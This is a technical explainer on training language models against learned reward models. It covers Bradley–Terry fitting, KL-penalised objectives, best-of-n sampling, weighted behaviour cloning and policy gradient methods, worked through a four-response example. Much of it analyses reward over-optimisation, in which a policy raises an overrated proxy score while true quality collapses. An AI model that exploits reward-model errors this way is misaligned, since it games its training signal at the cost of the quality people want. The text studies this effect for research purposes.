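# Weighted behaviour cloning and policy gradient against a learned reward model, and the risk of over-optimisation

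## How a reward learned from preferences is used to train a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when quality is easier to recognise than to specify, such as whether a summary is faithful to the original or whether an answer is helpful. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score. Further training then shifts the first model towards outputs with higher scores.

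That last step has two main forms. In weighted behaviour cloning, the model imitates sampled responses, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A policy gradient method estimates which small change to the model's parameters would raise its average score fastest, makes that change, and repeats. In both cases the score is only a proxy for quality, and training can raise it while quality stalls or falls.

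The *policy*, written π, is the model being trained. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the policy before this stage of training, usually a language model that has already had supervised training on good examples. The *reward model* is a separate model that scores responses, and its score r̂ is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality that developers actually want.

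### From a human choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a pair of responses from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments of many language models' answers. When asked who the South African president was, Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The human judge preferred GPT-4's reply.

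The reward model gets only one bit of information from this comparison, which is which reply won. The reply may have won because of the right name, the caveat or the extra length, and a reward model fitted to many such labels may pick up any of the three. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and found that their reward models favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

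Labellers compare samples instead of marking them because comparisons are easier to give consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, first tried marks from 1 to 10. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and the marks drifted as the policy's output changed. People still disagree about comparisons, though. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four samples, they agreed about 60% of the time, against 25% for chance.

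Turning choices into scores requires some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response a to response b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the reward model means finding parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of the logistic loss:

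−log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected))

A reward model that scores the preferred response 3 points higher than the other incurs a loss of 0.05 on that pair. If it scores the preferred response 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05, so confident mistakes have a large effect on the fit. The reward model is normally a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of predicting words. Liu and colleagues point out that if training changed only that final layer, the fit would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

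The choices a reward model predicts depend only on the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response changes none of these predictions, so the model's zero point is arbitrary and developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

### A four-response example

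Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.01 | 5 | −3 |

The reward model scores A, B and C correctly but scores D far too high. D might be a long, confident answer based on invented facts. The reference policy's expected proxy reward is 0.30 × 1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.73, and its expected true reward is 0.65.

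The reward model therefore looks good on the reference policy's output. It correctly orders about 97% of pairs of different responses, because only about 3% of those pairs include D. With just four possible responses, a few thousand comparisons would expose the mistake. But a real prompt has an astronomical number of possible responses, nearly all of them as rare as D or far rarer, and the comparisons cover almost none of them. In the standard pipeline, as described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, so the data are sparsest for the responses that policy rarely produces.

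### KL divergence and the penalised objective

It therefore matters how far training has moved the policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for distributions P and Q over responses y:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the log of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of e, about 2.7.

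KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a true distance, although people often call it one. If a policy gives D half the time and splits the other half among A, B and C in their old proportions, KL(π‖π_ref) is 1.61 nats and KL(π_ref‖π) is only 0.64, because D's fifty-fold increase has a weight of one half in the first average and one hundredth in the second. If the policy instead never gives D, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.01 and KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares the survey's title, explains that KL(π‖π_ref) is generally large when the new policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference policy almost never gives, while KL(π_ref‖π) is large when the new policy rarely gives responses that are common under the reference policy.

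Most RLHF implementations penalise KL(π‖π_ref). The objective, which both weighted behaviour cloning and policy gradient methods approximate, is to find the policy that maximises

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E_π[r̂] is the expected proxy reward of the policy's responses, and β, the *temperature*, is the penalty per nat. A lower β means stronger optimisation. The reference policy has no penalty, so it scores 0.73 for any β. The policy that gives D half the time has an expected proxy reward of 2.84. At β = 1 it scores 2.84 − 1.61 = 1.23, which is higher than the reference policy's score. At β = 2 it scores −0.39, which is lower. Its true reward is −1.16 regardless of β.

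In practice developers subtract β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) from the reward of each sampled response y, which gives the same penalty on average. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β in some experiments (0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts) and in others adjusted it during training to keep the divergence near 6 or 10 nats.

As D illustrates, the main purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are informative. The penalty also preserves variety, because a policy that collapsed onto one high-scoring response would incur a large penalty. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style. When they trained a policy for positive sentiment without the penalty, its continuation of a love scene included the words "sound flowed instantly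 easily easily easily".

The penalty is still imprecise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) notes that KL divergence does not account for reward. A policy can drift far in directions that affect neither proxy nor true reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour while adding very few nats of KL.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Each reward function has its own best policy under the objective, so DPO can work backwards from the policy to the reward. It treats β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the reward of response y and fits the policy itself to the human choices with the logistic loss.

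### Best-of-n sampling

It is possible to optimise against a reward model without any training of the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Researchers like it because it is simple and because a short formula gives its divergence from the reference policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking responses. Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the reference policy's output that it beats. For a single draw from the reference policy, u is uniformly distributed, while for the best of n draws it has density n u^(n−1). Since the uniform density is 1, n u^(n−1) is also the ratio of a response's best-of-n probability to its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over best-of-n draws. The average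 of log u over these draws is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 gives a KL(π‖π_ref) of 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues found in their experiment that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples for a single response. Because the divergence grows only logarithmically with n, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends best-of-n only for small amounts of optimisation and reinforcement learning beyond that. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives n − 1 − log n as the bound on the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π). At n = 1,000 this bound is about 992 nats, because best-of-1,000 almost never returns the middling responses that the reference policy often gives.

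Much of the literature treated log n − (n − 1)/n as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that n draws hardly ever contain a repeat, which is a fair description of long text and a poor one of one-word answers. It is also poor for the four-response example, where the exact values are easy to compute:

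| n | Probability of D | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Exact KL (nats) | KL by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.65 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.18 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 3.90 | −1.17 | 2.87 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 5.00 | −3.00 | 4.60 | 5.91 |

### Over-optimisation

Proxy reward rises throughout that table. True reward also rises at first, because choosing higher scores mostly means choosing C over A and B. True reward peaks at 1.44 when n is 7. After that, the extra samples mainly bring in more of D, and true reward falls far below where it started.

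*Over-optimisation* is the part of the process in which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. Gao and colleagues use the term in this sense and treat the effect as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A plateau in true reward is milder, because the later samples are wasted but do no harm. For example, if D had a true reward of 2, the same as C, true reward would climb towards 2 and stay there while the proxy kept rising to 5.

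Over-optimisation is also easy to confuse with overfitting, and Stiennon and colleagues wrote "overfits" when their summaries got worse under heavy optimisation. Lambert distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy earns more proxy reward even on prompts it has never seen, but proxy reward is a flawed measure of quality. Overfitting can contribute to over-optimisation, since a reward model that has overfitted its comparisons will contain more errors for a policy to exploit. But the standard test for overfitting, a check on held-out data, does not catch over-optimisation if the same reward model does the scoring. Best-of-100 in the example would pass this test with an average score of 3.90.

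## Weighted behaviour cloning, derived step by step

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, so every answer requires n draws. Weighted behaviour cloning moves this sampling to training, and the trained policy then gives high-scoring responses more often without repeated draws. The method works because the penalised objective has an exact solution, which the policy can learn to imitate from weighted samples from the reference policy.

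### The best policy under the penalised objective

Writing out the KL divergence as a sum turns the objective into

Σ π(y) [r̂(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Because r̂(y) equals β log exp(r̂(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β)))

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

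π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, so the best policy is π* itself, which makes the divergence zero and scores β log Z. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derived the same form by starting instead from a fixed limit on the KL divergence, with β as the Lagrange multiplier that enforces it.

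For the four-response example at β = 1, the calculation is short:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | exp(r̂/β) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.40 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.01 | 5 | 148.4 | 1.48 | 0.35 |

The products add up to Z = 4.20, so the target scores log 4.20 = 1.44, compared with 1.23 for the policy that gives D half the time. The target raises the share of the overrated response D from 1% to 35%. This share depends heavily on the temperature, falling to 7% at β = 2 and rising to 94% at β = 0.5.

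### From the target to weighted imitation

For a real language model, Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it or draw samples from π* directly. But a policy can still be fitted to π*. One measure of the mismatch is

KL(π*‖π) = Σ π*(y) log π*(y) − Σ π*(y) log π(y)

Only the second sum depends on π. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average log-probability that the policy gives to responses from π*, which is ordinary supervised learning with π* as the teacher. Substituting the formula for π* gives

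Σ π*(y) log π(y) = (1/Z) E_ref[exp(r̂(y)/β) log π(y)]

The average E_ref runs over samples from the reference policy, which are easy to get. Each sample becomes a training example with weight exp(r̂/β). (The objective itself contains the opposite divergence, KL(π‖π*), which policy gradient methods reduce.)

For a single prompt, 1/Z only rescales the loss. With many prompts, Z varies, and leaving out 1/Z gives more influence to prompts whose responses all score well. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, note a similar effect when the weights are plain rewards, where fitting errors count for more in states with higher value. The imbalance would not matter if the policy could fit every prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the prompt's average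 reward, reduces the imbalance. It multiplies all of a prompt's weights by the same factor, so π* stays the same. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, A.

The whole algorithm is:

1. Draw several responses to each prompt from the reference policy.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Subtract the prompt's average score, or a learned prediction of it, to get the response's advantage A.
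4. Give the response the weight w = exp(A/β), up to some maximum.
5. Adjust the policy's parameters to increase the sum of w log π(y) over the samples, holding the weights fixed. For text, log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.
6. Stop, or return to step 1 with the new policy as the source of samples.

Step 5 needs only standard fine-tuning code and one weight per example. It is also stable because the weights are never negative. With a negative weight, training could increase the objective without limit by driving a response's probability towards zero, where the logarithm goes to minus infinity. In weighted cloning, a bad response loses probability only because other responses gain it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing the negative examples bounds the objective above but also keeps the policy closer to its data, which limits how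 much it can improve before it needs new samples.

### How the methods in the family set their weights

*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) built on earlier work by Dayan and Hinton to teach robot arms which motor commands produce a desired hand movement. Peters and Schaal considered policy gradients too slow for learning on a running robot, and random search too erratic. Each command had a cost c, and its weight was exp(−τc) divided by the sum of these exponentials over the batch. Their policy was a normal distribution whose mean was a linear function of the robot's state, so step 5 reduced to weighted least squares, which has an exact solution.

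The parameter τ corresponds to 1/β. After each round, Peters and Schaal set τ to the inverse of the weighted average cost, so the weights became more selective as the arm improved. This made learning four times as fast in a one-dimensional test. After about two hours of real-time training, the commands for a simulated arm with three joints were almost identical to the optimal ones.

Peng and colleagues made two changes to reward-weighted regression, which puts the total reward in the exponent. A robot in a favourable position collects plenty of reward whatever it does, so that method copies its good and bad actions alike. Their *advantage-weighted regression* uses the advantage instead, which requires fitting a second model to predict the expected reward from each state. They also kept data from earlier rounds, so the reference policy became a mixture of past policies. They held β fixed and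 capped the weights, because an occasional huge weight made the gradients explode.

Developers of language models often use a cruder rule, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which gives a weight of 1 to responses that pass some test and 0 to the rest. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) keeps the best of several responses to each prompt, while ReST (reinforced self-training) keeps those above a threshold. Both methods then repeat the process with the improved policy.

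*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) shows that filtering is a limiting case of the formula for π*. If correct responses score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, then as β approaches zero, the probability of an incorrect response under π* also approaches zero, while correct responses keep the same relative probabilities as in the original model. Fitting a policy to filtered samples from the original model is then the same maximum-likelihood problem as before.

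For graded rewards, filtering differs from using a low β. In the example, π* puts all its probability on D as β approaches zero. A filter that keeps scores of 2 or more gives C 95% and D only 5%, because it treats scores of 2 and 5 the same. The filtered policy earns an expected proxy reward of 2.15 with a KL divergence of 1.61 nats, while π* at β = 1 earns 2.63 with 1.19 nats. The filter therefore raises proxy reward less efficiently, but it limits the damage from a badly overrated response, because a filter that accepts one sample in five can multiply a response's probability by at most five.

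Recent robot projects still use the exponential weights. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained robots to look for things, such as an object on a bookshelf, using only a wrist camera in that case. Whether a movement was good depends on where the hidden object is, which the camera image may not show. They therefore estimated the advantage with models that received extra information during training, such as the object's true position, and used exp(A/β) to weight the imitation loss for a policy that received only the camera image. They tested the method on eight manipulation tasks, some of them simulated, with three kinds of robot, starting from small sets of demonstrations that were often far from optimal.

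*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) applied the weights to a garment-folding robot by changing how often each video frame entered training. The sampling probability was proportional to exp(A), with A limited to between −2 and 2, so the best frames appeared about 55 times as often as the worst. On average this is equivalent to weighting the loss, but it uses little computing time on frames with small weights. The system also took the advantage as an input. It came first of 62 teams in the simulation round of a 2026 competition, with a success rate of 79.6%, but the project had few controlled comparisons, so it is hard to say how much the weighting contributed.

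Larchenko avoided policy gradients for two reasons. The robot's policy turned random noise into movements by a process called flow matching, which fits poorly with methods built on log-probabilities. Valid movements also make up a tiny fraction of all possible outputs, so pushing the policy away from a bad movement would mostly push it towards an invalid one. Larchenko called the choice "a subjective bet" and said its main weakness was very limited exploration.

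### Coverage and effective sample size

The derivation assumes unlimited samples. With 16 samples from the reference policy, the chance of drawing D at least once is 1 − 0.99^16, or 15%. In the other 85% of batches, there is no example of D to imitate, however high its score would have been. A typical batch without D has eight As, five Bs and three Cs, and an exact fit gives C about half the probability and D none.

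If D does appear once, alongside eight As, four Bs and three Cs, it carries 78% of the total weight. No batch of 16 can give D a share near the correct 35%, because even a single D among 15 Cs would carry 57%. A 95% chance of seeing D requires about 300 samples, and the same chance of seeing a response with a probability of one in a million requires about three million. Exponential weights therefore depend on *coverage*, since they can amplify only those responses that the reference policy gives often enough to appear in the data.

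A standard diagnostic is the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw²

which equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. The batch with one D has an effective sample size of 1.6. A network with billions of parameters can easily memorise so little data. It will then reproduce that response's exact wording and incidental details along with whatever earned the high score. In large samples, the effective size in this example settles at 7.6% of the actual number, so 1,000 responses are worth about 76.

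A high effective sample size can be misleading. The typical batch without D has an effective sample size of 9.2 even though it is missing a third of the target distribution, because the formula uses only the weights in the sample.

Raising β to 2 increases the effective size of the batch with one D from 1.6 to 6.4, and capping the weights at 20 has a similar effect. Both remedies change the target, and the cap reduces D's share of it from 35% to 7%. A cap therefore makes training steadier and also limits optimisation, even when developers add it only to make training steadier.

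Overfitting can also make the weights irrelevant. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) proved in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* that if no state in the data occurs with more than one action, advantage-weighted regression converges to a policy that repeats the recorded action with probability 1, even if that action was bad. This happens because the weights determine the balance between different actions in the same state, and here each state has only one. The same would happen to a language model trained to convergence on a single response per prompt.

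They demonstrated the problem with a game in which the player flips bits and gains a point for each change from 0 to 1. Advantage-weighted regression began to fail with only 8 bits, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to flip even one zero. Their variant, which compares several actions in each state using a learned estimate of their value, still did well with 30 bits. The equivalent remedy is easy to apply in RLHF, because developers can sample as many responses to a prompt as they like and score each one with the reward model.

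### Repeated rounds and the need for an anchor

Sampling again from the improved policy is the obvious cure for poor coverage. But the second round starts from π_1, which is proportional to π_0 exp(r̂/β), and multiplies by exp(r̂/β) again. After k exact rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(k r̂(y)/β)

Running k rounds at temperature β produces the same policy as a single round at β/k, so ten rounds at β = 10 are equivalent to one round at β = 1. In the example at β = 1, D's share is 35% after one round, 94% after two and 99.7% after three. Each round penalises KL divergence only from the previous policy, so nothing limits the total divergence from the original one. Iterated cloning therefore converges to the response with the highest proxy reward, as long as the starting policy gives that response some probability and the samples include it.

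Štrupl and colleagues proved a general version of this for weights proportional to the reward itself. If the policy can represent any distribution, each round raises the expected reward unless the actions the policy takes in any given state already have equal value, and the process converges to a global optimum. When the reward is a learned proxy, the process converges to the proxy's optimum, D.

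Proportional weights require positive rewards, so the result depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every score in the example gives D a probability of 3.5% after one round and 98% after ten. Adding 10 gives it 1.4% after one round. Exponential weights avoid this problem because the added constant cancels on division by Z.

Štrupl and colleagues showed that transforming the reward can change which policy is optimal when rewards are random, contrary to an earlier claim by Peters and Schaal. Suppose one action always pays 3 and another pays 0 or 4 with equal chance. The first has the higher average reward, 3 against 2, but with weights exp(r/β) and β = 1, the second has the higher average weight, 27.8 against 20.1. A reward model that gives each response one fixed score avoids this problem.

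To keep the target fixed over many rounds, training must stay anchored to the original policy, π_0. One way is to multiply each sample's weight by π_0(y)/π_{k−1}(y), which cancels the effect of the earlier rounds. Another is to add a KL penalty, always measured against π_0. Restarting from old parameters is not enough. Larchenko three times rolled the simulated robot's policy back to a checkpoint several days old and retrained it on all the data collected since. This helped the policy escape local optima, but much of the data came from later policies, so the target had already moved.

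### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound

Filtered fine-tuning also has a direct connection to the unpenalised goal of reinforcement learning, the expected reward J. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing J as an average over the reference policy's samples, for a reward R that is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

J = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y)) R(y)]

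For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x. Applying this to the probability ratio gives

J ≥ E_ref[R(y) log π(y)] + constant

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the successful samples, up to constants, so fine-tuning on filtered data raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Qin and Springenberg acknowledge that the underlying mathematics goes back to early work on reward-weighted regression. They applied it to fine-tuning large models, where they considered it underexplored, and used it to explain when filtering falls short.

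The bound is exact when π equals π_ref, since x and 1 + log x are equal at x = 1. It loosens as π moves away from π_ref. The gap between x and 1 + log x is 0.3 at a probability ratio of 2 and 6.7 at a ratio of 10. Qin and Springenberg illustrate the consequence with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, the right lever always gives 1, and the reference policy chooses between them at random. Filtering for success leaves twice as many right pulls as left pulls, so the fine-tuned policy pulls right two-thirds of the time. Its average reward rises from 3/4 to 5/6, but always pulling right would give 1.

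Fine-tuning doesn't reach the best policy, which never pulls the left lever, because some of the successes came from that lever. A policy that never pulls left gives those examples zero probability, so their log-probability, and therefore the bound, is minus infinity. The filter discarded the failures, which would have shown that the left lever is worse.

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce another distribution, q, and give each successful sample the weight q(y)/π_ref(y). The bound becomes exact when q equals the current policy, so they let q follow the policy during training with a delay. As the policy starts to favour the right-hand lever, examples of pulling that lever gain weight, which makes the policy favour it more, until it pulls no other lever. The reweighted old samples take the place of fresh ones from the improved policy. When q equals the policy at every step,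 the gradient of the weighted log-likelihood is the policy gradient.

The drawback is again that a few weights become very large. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a difference of 1% per token grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Qin and Springenberg therefore clipped and smoothed the ratios. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, on 1,000 selected reasoning traces. It scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces.

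That difference is three of the competition's 30 questions. The traces also came from Google's Gemini, whose probabilities were unavailable, so Qin and Springenberg used the untrained Qwen model in place of the true reference policy. The result is encouraging for the method in practice, but it is not a clean test of the bound.

*GFT* (2026) explains that ordinary fine-tuning is equivalent to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and a weight of 1/π(y), which becomes very large when the model assigns the demonstration a low probability. Dynamic fine-tuning, a closely related method from 2025, cancels this factor by weighting each demonstration by the model's own probability for it.

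Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) proved in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this too gives a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning. But they also found a feedback loop. Demonstrations that are already probable under the model gain weight, training makes them more probable still, and the effective sample size shrinks. They counter this with a small KL penalty towards the original model.

Llama-2-7B averaged 31.4% on three medical tests before training. After training on 10,000 medical questions, it averaged 29.2% with dynamic fine-tuning alone and 42.0% with the anchor penalty added. Adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 33.4% to 31.0%. In mathematics, with a different model, the penalty raised the score of dynamic fine-tuning only from 27.8% to 28.8% after 10,000 examples, and lowered it slightly after 30,000. So the penalty seems to have helped mainly by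 restraining the self-reinforcing weights, and mainly in medicine, where those weights had done harm.

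## Policy gradient, and what separates it from weighted cloning

Weighted cloning trains the policy to imitate samples, weighted to approximate a target distribution, π*. A policy gradient method instead draws responses from the current policy, scores them, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises the expected score fastest, so it doesn't need samples that approximate π*. With the usual KL penalty, its optimum is still π*.

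### The gradient of the expected score

The expected proxy reward is E_π[r̂] = Σ π(y) r̂(y). The scores do not depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is Σ r̂(y) ∇π(y). Sampling cannot estimate this sum as it stands, because it is not an average over the policy's responses. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns it into one:

∇E_π[r̂] = E_π[r̂ ∇log π]

Each sampled response adds to the policy gradient estimate its score times the gradient of its log-probability. The reward model only provides the score, so training doesn't require differentiating through it.

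Probabilities always add up to 1, so E_π[∇log π] = Σ ∇π = 0. Subtracting a constant b from every score therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

∇E_π[r̂] = E_π[(r̂ − b) ∇log π]

As in weighted cloning, b is the baseline and r̂ − b is the advantage.

In the four-response example, suppose that each response has its own logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. At the reference policy, the gradient on a logit is π(y)(r̂(y) − 0.73), which is −0.365 for A, +0.081 for B, +0.241 for C and +0.043 for D. D beats the average score of 0.73 by much more than C does, but the policy produces D only 1% of the time, so D's logit hardly moves. The gradient on D's logit grows as D becomes more common. If the other three responses keep the same proportions relative to each other, the gradient is 0.39 when D has a 10% share and 1.08 when it has 50%.

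After ten repetitions of the exact step, with a step size of 1 and no penalty, C has 89% of the probability and D has 0.7%. D's probability has fallen because C's logit rose faster. D needs more than 100 steps to overtake C. True reward climbs above 1.9 before then and collapses towards −3 afterwards. A real network has no separate logit for each response, so an update that favours C could also raise D if the two share a confident style.

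The baseline matters because training estimates the gradient from sampled responses. Estimated from one response, the gradient on A's logit has a variance of 0.19 without a baseline and 0.06 with b = 0.73. The reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and if every score were 10 higher, the variance without a baseline would be 29. With a baseline that was also 10 higher, it would still be 0.06.

The KL penalty adds one term. Differentiating −β KL(π‖π_ref) gives −β E_π[log(π/π_ref) ∇log π], plus a part that vanishes because E_π[∇log π] = 0. The full gradient is

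E_π[(r̂ − β log(π/π_ref) − b) ∇log π]

At the reference policy the penalty term is zero, so the first step is the same for every β.

### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, applies the formula directly:

1. Draw responses from the current policy.
2. Score each one and subtract β log(π/π_ref).
3. Subtract the baseline to get an advantage.
4. Move the parameters along the average of advantage × ∇log π.
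5. Discard the samples and return to step 1.

Sampling from a large language model is slow, and step 5 throws each batch away after one update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a batch for several updates. After the first, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, π_old, so PPO corrects for the change with the probability ratio ρ = π/π_old. It maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

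where A is the advantage and clip limits ρ to the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a response with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the gradient stays on to bring it back. Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but it puts no hard limit on the ratio, because updates for other responses can still push it. In language models, PPO usually computes a ratio for each token and takes its baseline from a second trained network that predicts the reward.

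Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that second network. It draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, usually divides by the group's standard deviation, and then uses PPO's clipped objective. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used a typical configuration of 64 prompts per step, eight responses to each, two passes over the batch, ε = 0.2 and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

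Dividing by the standard deviation limits the influence of a single overrated response. In a group of four As, two Bs, one C and one D, D's advantage is 2.4, whereas its cloning weight at β = 1 is 148. In a group of eight, the advantage could never exceed about 2.6, even if the reward model gave D a score of 500. But a group whose scores differ by only 0.01 produces updates as large as a group whose scores differ by 5, so noise in the reward model can count as much as a real difference.

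*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) describes REINFORCE and its variants, such as PPO, GRPO and CISPO, as the predominant reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls GRPO dominant for tasks where a program can check the answer, and notes that some recent work drops the KL penalty.

### The same target, measured in opposite directions

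The derivation of π* showed that the penalised objective equals

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

This holds for the reference policy at β = 1, where log Z − KL(π_ref‖π*) = 1.44 − 0.71 = 0.73. Dymetman points out that the identity also covers restricted policies, so among the policies that a network can represent, the one with the highest objective has the smallest KL(π‖π*). Policy gradient therefore reduces KL(π‖π*), while weighted cloning reduces KL(π*‖π). Both are zero only at π*, so the direction matters when the network cannot represent π* or training stops before reaching it.

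The usual illustration is a target with two separate peaks, one holding 60% of the probability and the other 40%, and a policy that can fit only one. Reproducing the larger peak exactly gives KL(π‖π*) = log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats, and reproducing the smaller gives 0.92. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the general rule that such a policy is *mode-seeking*, meaning it settles on the heaviest peak, and that it incurs no separate penalty for the peaks it misses.

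KL(π*‖π) is infinite if the policy gives either peak zero probability, so the policy has to spread out to cover both, which is called *mode-covering* behaviour. Suppose the target has narrow peaks at −3 (with 60% of the probability) and +3 (with 40%), and the policy is a single bell curve. The best fit then has its centre at −0.6 and a standard deviation of about 3, which puts much of its probability between the peaks, where the target has almost none. In text, the equivalent would be a bad answer that blends two good ones.

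In the four-response example, a policy that can give only one response would choose D at β = 1, because D's target probability is 35% and C's is 33%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that two responses have equal target probability when the difference between their rewards equals β times the difference between their reference log-probabilities. For C and D this happens at β = 3 / log 19 = 1.02. Raising β from 1 to just above 1.02 would therefore switch the policy from D, whose true reward is −3, to C, whose true reward is 2.

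The two labels apply only when the policy is restricted in the shapes it can take. GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a bell curve to a two-peaked target, and it behaved as the labels suggest. A distribution free to take any shape reproduced both peaks under either divergence. *TMPO* (2026) cites Pinsker's inequality to argue that only KL(π*‖π) gives a quantitative guarantee of diversity. The inequality keeps every response's probability within √(δ/2) of its target when the divergence is δ. But it holds for both directions of the divergence, so a policy within 0.02 nats of π* by either measure has every probability within 0.1 of its target.

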